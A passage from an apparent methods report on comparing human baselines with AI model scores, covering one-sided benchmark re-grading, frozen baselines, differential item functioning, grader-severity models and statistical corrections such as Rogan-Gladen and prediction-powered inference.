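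Zhang and colleagues collected human answers to this exam, and their assisted novices scored 27.8% on 18 questions. Claude Opus 4.5's original score is about 2 points higher, and its corrected score is 11 points higher. If the novices were graded with the original answer keys, the extra 9 points come from correcting the keys for the model but not for the novices. Neither lead is reliable, since the model answered a much larger set of questions. But if wrong keys were as common among the novices' 18 questions as FutureHouse found in biology and chemistry, about five of those keys were wrong, and correcting each one could change the novices' score by 5.6 points.

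### Reviewing only what a model got wrong

Expert time is expensive, so reviewers look where they expect to find mistakes. If they check only the questions that a model failed, they will find correct answers that were marked wrong but miss any incorrect answers that were marked right. Suppose a model scores 58 out of 100, and the marking contains six errors in each direction, so that its true score is also 58. A review of the 42 failed questions raises the score to 64, which is 6 points too high even though each of the six changes is correct.

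SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems. For each problem, a model reads a description of a fault in a real program and writes a fix, and automated tests that the model can't see check whether the fix works. Three engineers reviewed each problem before the set was released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which covered only the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these problems.

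They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In about a third of the problems, the tests required the fix to be written in one particular way, such as with a function name that was not in the description. In almost a fifth, the tests checked for features that were not in the description, the same fault as in Part 6 of the virology exercise.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems reviewed. It amounts to 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full 500, since the review left out the other 362. Tests lax enough to pass a broken fix would mostly be among those 362, because a lax test is easy to pass. The review therefore gives good evidence that correct fixes failed, but very little evidence of how many broken fixes passed.

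After this result, OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. Raising its own models' scores instead would have been a one-sided correction. OpenAI also looked for errors in the models' favour. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, which a review of the model's failures alone would have missed. In its written reasoning on one of them, GPT-5.2 used the software's release notes to work out an unstated requirement. Further probing showed that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory.

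The benchmark has no human arm, so this audit left no human scores out of date. It does imply a human score of 100%, because the tests came with the programmers' fixes for the original bugs, and those fixes pass every test. If an engineer working only from the description could not pass the 82 faulty problems, that engineer could score at most about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, so a reader who put it 19 points behind human programmers would be badly mistaken.

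OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken.

Britain's AI Security Institute has checked scores selectively in the opposite direction. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes tests in which models write plans for experiments and an autograder scores each plan from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as feasible. Human experts then re-graded a random sample of the plans that the autograder had scored as feasible. On a plant genetics task, they downgraded more than 70% of the sample. A common reason was that the rubric required the plan to name one component exactly, and the autograder had accepted vaguer answers.

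The autograder had rated 86% of o1-preview's plans feasible. If that model's plans were typical and each downgrade meant a fail, fewer than 26% would have passed the experts' marking. But the sample contained no plans that the autograder had failed, so the experts could not correct any wrongful fails. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that the autograder gives low scores to valid approaches that the rubric doesn't list.

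It makes sense for a safety institute to concentrate on feasible plans, because those are the ones that might matter. But if the institute had compared the model's corrected scores with scores that the autograder alone had given to scientists' plans, the model would have looked much weaker than it was. The institute made no such comparison because it had no expert baseline for the task.

### How far marks move from one round to the next

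Marks also change when the key and the rubric stay the same. The institute's autograder marked every plan ten times, and the researchers used the median to limit the effect of outliers. Changing the autograder can make a larger difference. Rao and Callison-Burch gave several graders the same texts and criteria. On replies written by AI assistants, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same mark as the human raters 39.2% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 54.6%, so switching from one to the other would change at least 15% of the marks.

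On the essays by people learning English, Jev matched 13.4% of the human marks and Perplexity's Decider matched 47.1%, so replacing one with the other would change at least a third of the marks. The Decider's marks also depended on the form of the request. On the assistants' replies, it matched 63.1% of the human marks when it chose between labelled options and 55.3% when it placed the reply on a scale, so at least 7.8% of its marks differed between the two formats. Some of these changes would cancel out, but a group's score could still move by several points.

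Human reviewers' verdicts can also change. All 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified passed a review by three engineers in 2024, but at least 82 failed a stricter review in 2026.

### Frozen human baselines

A frozen human baseline is a score from people who took a test once, which evaluators compare with each new model's score. OpenAI's September 2026 safety report for GPT-6 Astra relies on two such baselines from 2025, the virologists' score on the Virology Capabilities Test and the scientists' score on the written version of ProtocolQA. Reusing these scores saves a lot of expert time and does no harm as long as the questions, answer key, rubric and grader stay the same.

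The risk is greater for written answers than for select-all ones. A program can mark the virologists' select-all answers, so their score would go out of date only if the questions or the key changed. ProtocolQA uses written answers, and Astra trails the median scientist on it by only 0.6 points, less than the 0.9 that each question is worth. If a newer autograder accepted one more of Astra's answers and nobody re-marked the scientists' answers, Astra would move just ahead of the median.

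Models' working conditions can change in the same way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page that in February 2026 it significantly upgraded the software models use to work on the problems. Comparing a human score from before that date with later model scores would mean comparing it with models that had better software than earlier models did.

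Randomised trials are less exposed to the risk of re-grading only one arm, because both arms answer at about the same time. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested 1,174 adults on a business task, with or without an AI assistant, between September and November 2025. A later change to the marking could cover all their answers at once.

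Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has a human baseline that predates a major correction. In 2025, about forty strong mathematics students and specialists, in eight teams, worked on 23 of the problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that they had four and a half hours and could use the internet but not AI. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the eight teams together solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, or five problems. After adjusting for the difficulty of the full benchmark, Epoch estimated the human baseline at between 30% and 50%.

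A year later, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Human reviewers followed up. By 12 June, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose while the rankings stayed similar, and that Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the main set of problems. Neither the newsletter nor the changelog gives a new human score.

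One can estimate how much that omission matters. If 42% of the competition problems were faulty, every fault caused correct answers to be marked wrong, and people were right on faulty problems as often as on sound ones, then their measured score would be 58% of their true score.

| Human score | Measured in 2025 | Estimated after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average team, 23 problems | 19% | 33% |
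| Solved by at least one team, 23 problems | 35% | 60% |
| Epoch's range for the whole benchmark | 30% to 50% | 52% to 86% |

These estimates are probably too high, since some faults will not have affected the marking. Claude Fable 5 is still far ahead of the average team, and only the top of Epoch's range matches it. That top figure counts a problem as solved if any of the eight teams solved it. Epoch also doubted the adjustment for difficulty, because the same method would have given o4-mini about 37% on the full benchmark, when its real score was 19%.

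The original comparison with o4-mini is much less secure. The model led the average team by 3 points, less than the 4.3 points that a single problem is worth. On 15 of the 23 problems, neither o4-mini nor any team was credited with solving the problem, but if some of those problems were faulty, correct answers from either side may have been marked wrong.

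## Detecting a mismatch

Epoch found FrontierMath's faulty problems a year after the human teams worked on them. Evaluators can catch many mismatches sooner, and fixing one takes far less work before anyone has taken the test.

### Checks before the test

Evaluators can start by comparing the exact texts shown to people and models line by line. These include the model's whole prompt, with any standing instructions that the testing software adds, and the training material, on-screen instructions and question given to people. In LabOPBench, people and models saw identical questions but different instructions on how to answer, so comparing only the questions would have missed the mismatch. File-comparison software finds missing passages in seconds, but someone still has to judge whether each difference is fair, since people and models sometimes need different wording.

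A second check starts from the rubric. For every criterion, evaluators look for the sentence in each arm's instructions that asks for it. For Part 6 of the virology exercise, where Zhang and colleagues accidentally left a request out of the human prompt, the result would have looked like this:

| Criteria | Request in the models' prompt | Request in the human prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Seven shared criteria | Yes | Yes |
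| Three criteria on a further design detail | Yes | None |

The "None" would have shown the fault before the first participant started work. A line-by-line comparison would also have found it, because the two prompts differed. But if both prompts had omitted the request, they would have matched, and only the second check would have revealed three criteria that nobody was asked to meet.

Criteria that the instructions don't request can favour one arm even when both arms get the same instructions. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, seven of them requested, and people and models each meet five of those seven. If the models' longer answers happen to meet two of the other three criteria and people's short answers meet none, the models score 70% and the people 50%. Evaluators sometimes leave a request out on purpose, for example to see whether a test-taker thinks of a control experiment unprompted.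 This is legitimate if both arms know that unrequested additions can earn marks.

A pilot, in which a few people take the test early and then explain how they understood each question, catches problems that are hard to spot by reading the test. Five people are enough to reveal common misunderstandings but not rare ones. If 30% of people would misread an instruction, the chance that at least one of five does so is 83%, but it falls to 41% if only 10% would misread it.

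STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, includes an invented example of good practice in which three experts do a trial run of the test. The evaluators use the experts' experience to set the time limit, then exclude them from the human baseline. In another invented example, evaluators try out prompts on part of a test and check the model's answers for failures caused by the set-up. If only the model arm gets this kind of trial run, that difference is itself a mismatch.

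### Pass rates for each criterion

Once the answers have marks, the cheapest check is a table of pass rates for each criterion in each arm. The figures here are invented:

| Criterion | People | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| B | 40% | 48% | 8 points |
| C | 70% | 73% | 3 points |
| D | 5% | 65% | 60 points |
| Average | 42.5% | 61.5% | 19 points |

Without criterion D, the model's lead falls from 19 points to about 5. An instruction missing from one arm's prompt tends to produce a pass rate near zero in that arm and an ordinary rate in the other. A rate near zero in both arms suggests a wrong answer key or a request missing from both prompts.

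The failed answers help tell these explanations apart. If people never mention the subject of criterion D, they probably didn't realise they had to. If they discuss it but get it wrong, they more likely lacked the knowledge. Neither the table nor this follow-up is possible if the graders recorded only total scores.

### Testing the grader on both kinds of writing

Pass rates can also differ because the grader treats human and model writing differently. To check for this, evaluators draw answers at random from both arms, remove anything that identifies the arm, shuffle them, and have experts regrade them with the same rubric. The sample has to include both passed and failed answers.

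In a hypothetical sample of 100 answers from each arm, the original grader passes 40 human answers and 55 model answers, while experts regrading the same answers pass 52 and 54. The original grader therefore scored humans 12 points too low and the model 1 point too high, and the model's lead shrinks from 15 points to 2 under expert grading. Comparing the verdicts answer by answer also gives the original grader's sensitivity and specificity for each arm.

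Rewording human answers isolates the effect of style. A person or another model rewrites a set of them in the way models usually write, with full sentences and lists, but without adding or removing any facts. The grader then marks both versions. If the average rises from 5.1 points out of 10 to 5.9, style alone accounts for 8 percentage points. Xu and colleagues changed the style of answers in this way, but models had written all the original answers.

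The main danger is that the rewriter improves the content of the human answers by correcting a slip or filling in a skipped step, so experts need to compare each rewritten answer with the original. Evaluators can also run the test in reverse by condensing model answers into the terse style of a busy scientist. If style caused the human answers' gain after rewriting, the condensed model answers should lose marks. If they don't, the rewriter may have added substance to the human answers.

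### Comparing test-takers of equal ability

A model that is better overall tends to have higher pass rates on most criteria, even if the test is fair. Differential item functioning is a narrower problem, in which a question or criterion is harder for one group than for another group of equal overall ability. Test designers have long checked for it, for instance to find mathematics questions that penalise second-language speakers for their reading.

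The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts test-takers into ability groups, usually by their score on the rest of the test, and compares pass rates within each group. It combines the results into one odds ratio:

odds ratio = sum of (model passes × human fails ÷ N) ÷ sum of (model fails × human passes ÷ N)

Here N is the number of test-takers in an ability group, and each sum runs over all the groups. Take two groups of 40, each with 20 model answers and 20 people:

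| Ability group | Model pass | Model fail | Human pass | Human fail | Model pass × human fail ÷ 40 | Model fail × human pass ÷ 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 12 | 2 | 18 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| High | 16 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Sum | | | | | 10.0 | 1.0 |

The odds ratio is 10.0 ÷ 1.0 = 10, so at the same overall ability, the model's odds of meeting this criterion are ten times a person's. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

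A large gap in pass rates can disappear under this analysis. Suppose the low group has 10 model answers and 30 people, and the high group has 30 model answers and 10 people. Both the model and people pass 20% of the time in the low group and 80% in the high group. Overall, the model passes 65% of the time and people 35%, but both sums come to 2.4 and the odds ratio is 1. The model's lead on this criterion only reflects its lead on the rest of the test.

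Under the usual cut-offs, given in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026), an odds ratio of about 1.5 is a moderate difference and one of about 1.9 is large. At the lower cut-off, if one group passes half the time, the other passes about 39% of the time. A ratio of 10 is far above both cut-offs.

A combined ratio can hide variation between ability groups. In the worked example, the ratio is 6 in the low group and 16 in the high group. If a criterion favoured models in one group and people in the other, the combined ratio could be near 1. Logistic regression can test for such reversals by predicting the chance of a pass from ability and whether the answer came from a person or a model.

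### Students and chatbots on the same questions

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied both methods to two multiple-choice tests. One was a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 school students, and the other was the 40-question mathematical part of a university entrance exam, taken by over 4,800 people. They ran six chatbots 20 times each, matched chatbots to people by their scores on the other questions, and removed people whose scores fell in ranges no chatbot reached.

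The analysis was rerun 50 times for each test with a random sample of people in place of the chatbots. Any question flagged in these runs is a false alarm, because both groups are human. An evaluator who already has scores from enough people could easily run the same check without collecting new data.

The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions and 29 of the 40 exam questions. Logistic regression, with its own threshold for a meaningful effect, flagged 10 in each set. Mantel-Haenszel had also flagged all 20, but the two methods disagreed on which side had the advantage in every case.

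The raw chemistry results agree with the regression. Students did better on exactly the eight chemistry questions that the Mantel-Haenszel list marks as chatbot advantages. On one of them, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs were correct. Swapping the two groups in one of the calculations would produce this pattern. Zeinfeld and colleagues also read a ratio below 1 as a chatbot advantage, which reverses the convention in the formula above. Anyone using these methods should check the direction of each flag against the raw pass rates before interpreting it.

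### Few participants, repeated runs and ambiguous flags

Scientific evaluations rarely have hundreds of human participants. Even with 80 independent test-takers, the 95% confidence interval around the ratio of 10 in the worked example runs from about 3 to 32, and with 40 it runs from about 2 to 51. LabOPBench had five PhD participants, too few to divide into ability groups.

Twenty runs of one chatbot provide less information than twenty independent respondents would, because the runs share the same training and tend to repeat the same mistakes. If the correlation between runs of the same model were 0.5, the 120 answer sheets that Zeinfeld and colleagues collected would provide about as much information as 11 independent ones. Repeated runs do show how consistent a model is, and *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) interprets them this way.

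Testing more criteria also produces more false alarms. If evaluators test 100 criteria separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should expect about five. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which compares groups of models on a safety benchmark, also uses a stricter cut-off. It simulates data with no real differences, records the largest statistic on any item in each simulation, and sets the cut-off at the level this maximum exceeds only 5% of the time.

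Matching also fails if the human and model groups barely overlap in ability. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports earlier research in which strong models scored at the 95th to 99th percentile of humans on American school tests of mathematics and reading. On such tests, few people score high enough to be matched with the model.

Differential item functioning can detect a mismatch that affects a few criteria, but it can miss one that affects them all, because it uses the test itself to measure ability. If a grader is equally harsh on every human answer, people's scores fall across the whole test. The analysis then matches their answers with weaker model answers, and no criterion stands out.

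A mismatch that affects only some criteria can also produce false flags on the others. If three of ten criteria unfairly favour models, a person with the same total as a model must have done better on the other seven, which then seem to favour people. Analysts can limit this by removing flagged criteria from the ability score and repeating the calculation. That works less well when most of the test is flagged, as with the 17 of 22 chemistry questions, because few questions remain for matching people with models.

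Even a reliable flag doesn't explain the difference. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that if a personality test works differently for people and language models, either the test is flawed or the trait itself differs. Zeinfeld and colleagues looked for real differences, to help teachers design tests that are hard for chatbots, but an evaluator looking for mismatches would calculate the same odds ratios.

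The chatbots received each test as a PDF containing figures and formulas. A low score on a question with a figure could mean that a chatbot couldn't read the image or that it didn't know the chemistry. Changing the suspected cause and rerunning the test can show which explanation is right. If describing the figure in words removes the gap, the chatbot had trouble reading the image. Whether that counts as a mismatch depends on whether the evaluators meant to test image reading.

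### Estimating how strict each grader is

The Mantel-Haenszel method takes every mark as correct. The many-facet Rasch model also estimates the severity of each grader. For a criterion that an answer passes or fails, it assumes that

log odds of a pass = ability of the test-taker − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the grader

All three quantities are on the same scale. If an answer has a 50% chance of passing with one grader, it has about a 27% chance with a grader who is one unit stricter. Software estimates all the values together from the full set of marks.

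To look for differential grading error, an analyst adds a term that lets a grader's severity differ between arms. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used a very similar method to compare nine language models with human raters of hate speech in social media comments. They let each model's severity vary with the group that a comment targeted, and 82 of the 126 such adjustments were statistically significant. In a scientific evaluation, severity would instead vary with the arm that wrote the answer.

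All nine models were less severe than the median human rater, meaning here that they were more likely to rate a comment as hateful. Their severity also varied by question, departing significantly from the model's general severity in 30 of 90 combinations of model and question. The models were more likely than expected to apply the overall label "hate speech", but generally less likely than expected to rate a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence. Adding a constant to a model grader's marks would not have corrected both tendencies.

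Reversing the order of the questions also made most of the models stricter, significantly so for four of them. An easy precaution for scientific rubrics would therefore be to give the autograder the criteria in the same order for both arms. Judging hate speech is far more subjective than judging whether an experimental plan would work, and Sachdeva and Boudol say they haven't shown how well the method works in other fields.

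Model graders can be more lenient or stricter than human raters. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), which compared ways of marking teachers' answers, a language model was the most lenient grader, an older type of machine-learning system was the strictest, and human raters fell in between. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used Rasch analysis on over 100,000 marks that language models gave to essays. In four of its five comparisons between model versions, agreement with the reference marks changed along with severity. A routine agreement check would therefore often reveal that a new version grades differently.

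The Rasch model requires overlap between graders. If scientists mark only the human answers and an autograder marks only the model's, high model scores could mean better answers or a lenient autograder, and no calculation can distinguish between these explanations. The analysis can separate them if the scientists and the autograder both mark even a modest sample of each set of answers.

Fitting the statistical model separately to each set of graders creates a related problem. Each fit has its own zero point, so a severity of 0.5 in one doesn't mean the same as 0.5 in the other. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits human and model ratings of summaries separately in this way. When measuring severity, Sachdeva and Boudol avoided the problem by fixing the comments and questions at their values on the human scale.

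### What published reports disclose

Outsiders can check for mismatches only if the evaluators publish enough detail. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines from AI evaluations against its own checklist, which is based on research on measurement and AI evaluation and covers how researchers design, carry out and report a baseline. The paper concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

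STREAM draws on this work, citing it for the advice to choose the number of participants with a statistical power calculation and for the warning that evaluators sometimes shorten a test for people to save money. Its scoring gives one point for each criterion that a report fully satisfies and half a point for meeting the minimum. The requirements most relevant to comparisons with people are:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
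|---|---|---|
| Human participants | Number and qualifications | How evaluators recruited them |
| Human scores | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistic, important differences from the AI test |
| Human working conditions | Time allowed and resources | Incentives and time actually spent |
| Human graders | Qualifications and affiliation | Number and recruitment |
| Human grading | Instructions or rubric, and whether grading was blind | Graders per answer and how they settled disagreements |
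| Autograder | Underlying model, rubric and method of judging | Modifications, an example prompt, number of gradings per answer |
| Check on the autograder | Whether there was one, and who the human graders were | A measure of agreement, or a reason for having no check |

These rules would reveal many mismatches, but they have gaps. A report can earn half a point for its human scores without mentioning that people took a different version of the test. The check on an autograder can use model answers alone. STREAM also measures only how well a report describes an evaluation, so a badly mismatched comparison can earn full marks if the report describes it openly.

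*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three company reports from spring 2025. Two of its three authors usually scored each evaluation independently before all three settled disagreements, and they invited the companies to object.

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the minimum for at least one evaluation, and for eight of those, at least one report earned full credit. The reports met far fewer criteria for individual evaluations. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any evaluation, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

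The Gemini report gave no human scores, so Reed and colleagues added published ones to its chart. Gemini then appeared to beat experts on three of the six tests and roughly match them on the others. But on the virology test, the experts had answered the select-all version, which is harder than the single-choice version Gemini answered. Reed and colleagues disclose this in the caption. Such mismatches can easily arise when a report omits human scores and others add them from published work.

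The three reports are now old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. But a much broader survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), still found large gaps in about 102,000 published results from 635 benchmarks of all kinds. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the survey looked for, and 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The cards leave out pilot runs because these seldom appear in published material, so a reader usually can't tell whether anyone tried the human version of a test before the real participants took it.

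## Correcting a mismatch

An evaluator who finds a mismatch after the test has six remedies. From strongest to weakest, they are to collect the data again, re-grade every arm on the criteria they share, correct for the grader's measured errors, link the scores through common questions, report bounds, and withdraw the comparison. The stronger remedies preserve more of the original comparison but usually cost more or need records that many studies don't keep.

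### Collecting the data again

Evaluators can correct any mismatch by collecting new data under matched conditions. The easiest way is to rerun the models under the conditions that people had. Zhang and colleagues could give models the paper and the incomplete prompt that their virology participants received, then grade the new answers on the seven shared criteria. Repeating the original number of attempts would require 240 model answers and no new participants. However, this rerun would only compare people and models at reading a supplied paper. Comparing them at finding the literature would also require new participants.

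A rerun works best with the original models, but companies retire old models. If a newer model scores higher in the rerun, the increase may come from greater ability or from removing the mismatch, and researchers can't separate the two effects from the result.

Rerunning the human arms is harder. The original participants have already seen the task, and new ones may differ in ability. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on executives' decisions, relied on experts to evaluate the answers. It warns that different experts would produce different numbers, and that an organisation loses access to its experts over time. In an uplift study, evaluators should rerun control and treatment together, because random assignment doesn't make this year's control arm comparable to last year's treatment arm.

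Re-marking the final answers doesn't correct a mismatch in time, tools or attempts. An expert who stopped after half an hour might have found the right paper ten minutes later, but a grader can't give marks for an answer the expert never wrote.

Cruces and colleagues matched conditions across both arms of their trial of an AI assistant. They randomly assigned who got the assistant and gave everyone the same business task, one-hour limit and maximum payment. They ranked people for payment only against others in the same arm and education group, so working without AI didn't reduce anyone's chance of earning the full amount.

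Suppose experts score 40% after half an hour, while novices with AI score 34% after half an hour and 48% after an hour and a half. The novices' final score is 8 points higher than the experts', but at half an hour they are 6 points behind. People and models can't be matched exactly in this way, since an hour of work has no exact equivalent in computation. Evaluators can instead report a curve for each, showing people's scores at several times and the model's scores at several computation limits.

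Evaluators can use a curve of scores over time to estimate the longer arm's score at the shorter arm's time limit, but they can't use it to extend the shorter arm's results beyond that limit. People who know they have 90 minutes may also pace themselves, so their best guess at 30 minutes probably understates what they could do under a 30-minute limit.

Curves of scores over time are more reliable when both arms had the same time limit. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were closer to the answer key than controls at every checkpoint on all three of their select-all tests, so this advantage doesn't depend on when the researchers ended the test.

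If evaluators reported a model's best score out of ten attempts but saved all ten, they can report the average instead without collecting new data.

### Re-grading every arm on shared criteria

When the answers are comparable, evaluators can keep them and re-grade them. They list the criteria covered by both sets of instructions and have the same graders grade every arm's answers blind against that list. Re-grading only one arm would create a new mismatch. For Part 6 of the virology exercise, evaluators would re-grade at most 40 model answers and 15 human ones.

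Re-grading doesn't remove the longer prompt's effect on the rest of a model's answer. A model that divides 1,000 words evenly among ten criteria writes 100 words on each, but with seven criteria it could have written about 143, so the re-graded score may be too low. If the extra request gave the model a hint, the score may be too high. To measure the combined effect, evaluators can run the same model several dozen times on each prompt and grade both sets of answers on the seven criteria.

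The remaining score also measures a narrower skill. If the three dropped criteria concern one detail of an experimental design, a model that matches people on the other seven may still be much better or worse at that detail than they are. Each remaining criterion carries more weight, so one disputed mark moves the score for that part by 14 points instead of 10.

Evaluators should drop a criterion only if they inspect it and find a fault, such as scoring something the task didn't request. A large gap between human and model scores is not enough. Suppose a model leads people by 20 points on five criteria and trails by 20 points on five others, all because of real differences in ability. Their overall scores are equal, but dropping the first five as unfair to people would give people a 20-point lead. Differential item functioning can show which criteria to inspect.

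Blind re-grading works best when experts do it. A second autograder is a much weaker check because model graders tend to share mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that even companies' more expensive models repeated errors that the cheaper graders shared.

### Correcting for measured grading error

Experts can't always re-grade thousands of answers. They can mark a sample from each arm, which gives the autograder's sensitivity and specificity on that arm's writing. Evaluators can then work back from the observed pass rate to the true one:

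true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, rearranges the earlier formula for the observed pass rate to solve for the true rate. In the earlier example, half the answers in each arm were correct, but the grader passed 52.5% of model answers and 45% of human ones. Its sensitivity was 0.95 and its specificity 0.90 on model text, so the corrected model rate is 0.425 ÷ 0.85, or 50%. On human text, its sensitivity was 0.85 and its specificity 0.95, so the corrected human rate is 0.40 ÷ 0.80, also 50%.

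It's tempting to save money by combining the two samples and using one pair of error rates for both arms. Here the average sensitivity is 0.90 and the average specificity 0.925:

| | Model | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 52.5% | 45.0% | 7.5 points |
| Corrected with each arm's own error rates | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 points |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 54.5% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |

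The pooled correction makes the false gap larger because it subtracts the same amount from both observed rates, which leaves the gap unchanged, and then divides both by 0.825.

In real data, correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can strengthen a wrong ranking. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but two autograders scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Correcting with shared error rates widened these gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

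The autograders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and is the denominator in the Rogan-Gladen correction. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. One autograder's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections removed the confident wrong answer but left intervals about 100 points wide, because dividing by a number near zero magnifies small errors.

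Checking that J is similar in both arms helps, but it isn't enough. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. Both sets of answers in this study came from language models. Human and model answers may differ more in style, so sharing error rates between them is probably even riskier.

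The error rates are themselves estimates, and a confidence interval has to include their uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that does this. Without its small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp) ÷ w + t² × se(1 − se) ÷ r] ÷ J²

Here p is the observed rate, t is the corrected rate, n is the number of answers the autograder marked, and se and sp are the autograder's sensitivity and specificity. In the sample used to measure sensitivity and specificity, experts judged r answers right and w wrong.

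Suppose the autograder in the worked example marks 1,000 answers in each arm, and experts check 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each. The corrected gap is zero, with a 95% margin of about 11 points either way. Treating the error rates as exactly known would give a margin of about 5 points, which is far too narrow. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers per arm, the full margin falls to about 7 points.

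Very small samples can produce impossible corrected rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue rested on three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a larger sample of 70 pairs of review items that people had judged similar and 94 that they had judged different. The study built its intervals by redrawing both the papers and the two error rates 10,000 times. It still had to assume that those rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs the model judged.

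Sometimes it's better to ignore the autograder and use only the expert marks. By Lee and colleagues' formula, even in the most favourable case, an autograder with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both before a corrected score is more precise than the same number of expert marks alone. None of the seven model judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

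### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction applies to pass-or-fail marks, while many rubrics give partial credit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that works for averages of any kind:

corrected average = autograder's average on all answers − (autograder's average − experts' average on the sample)

Suppose an autograder gives a model's answers an average score of 6.4 out of 10. On a random sample of these answers, the autograder's average is 6.5 and expert graders' average is 6.0, so the corrected score is 6.4 − 0.5 = 5.9. The autograder gives people's answers an average of 5.2. On a sample of those, its average is 5.1 and the expert graders' is 5.7, so the corrected score is 5.2 + 0.6 = 5.8. The correction reduces the model's lead from 1.2 points to 0.1.

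The method requires no assumption about why the autograder errs, and it can give a more precise estimate than the expert marks alone. If marks have a standard deviation of 2 points, 50 expert marks give a 95% margin of error of 0.55 points. If the gap between autograder and expert has a standard deviation of 1 point, adding the autograder's marks on 1,000 answers reduces the margin to about 0.30 points.

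The basic prediction-powered formula requires the sample that experts check to represent the arm it comes from. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works if the sample has a higher share of wrong answers than the arm, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. Most versions of the prediction-powered formula also assume that earlier results don't influence which items experts see, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). An evaluator who sends experts only the suspicious-looking answers violates that assumption.

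Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends drawing at least 30 answers at random from each condition. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) found that with too few, the method can do worse than ordinary statistics on the expert marks alone. Arawjo also advises against using the same answers to tune the autograder and to correct it, because an autograder tuned to a sample will look more accurate on it than it is elsewhere.

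The correction is still needed when agreement with experts is high. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, uncorrected marks produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". A plausible reason is that when a grader makes little random error, a small, steady bias is more likely to show up as a finding.

How much the autograder adds depends on ρ², the square of the correlation between its marks and the experts':

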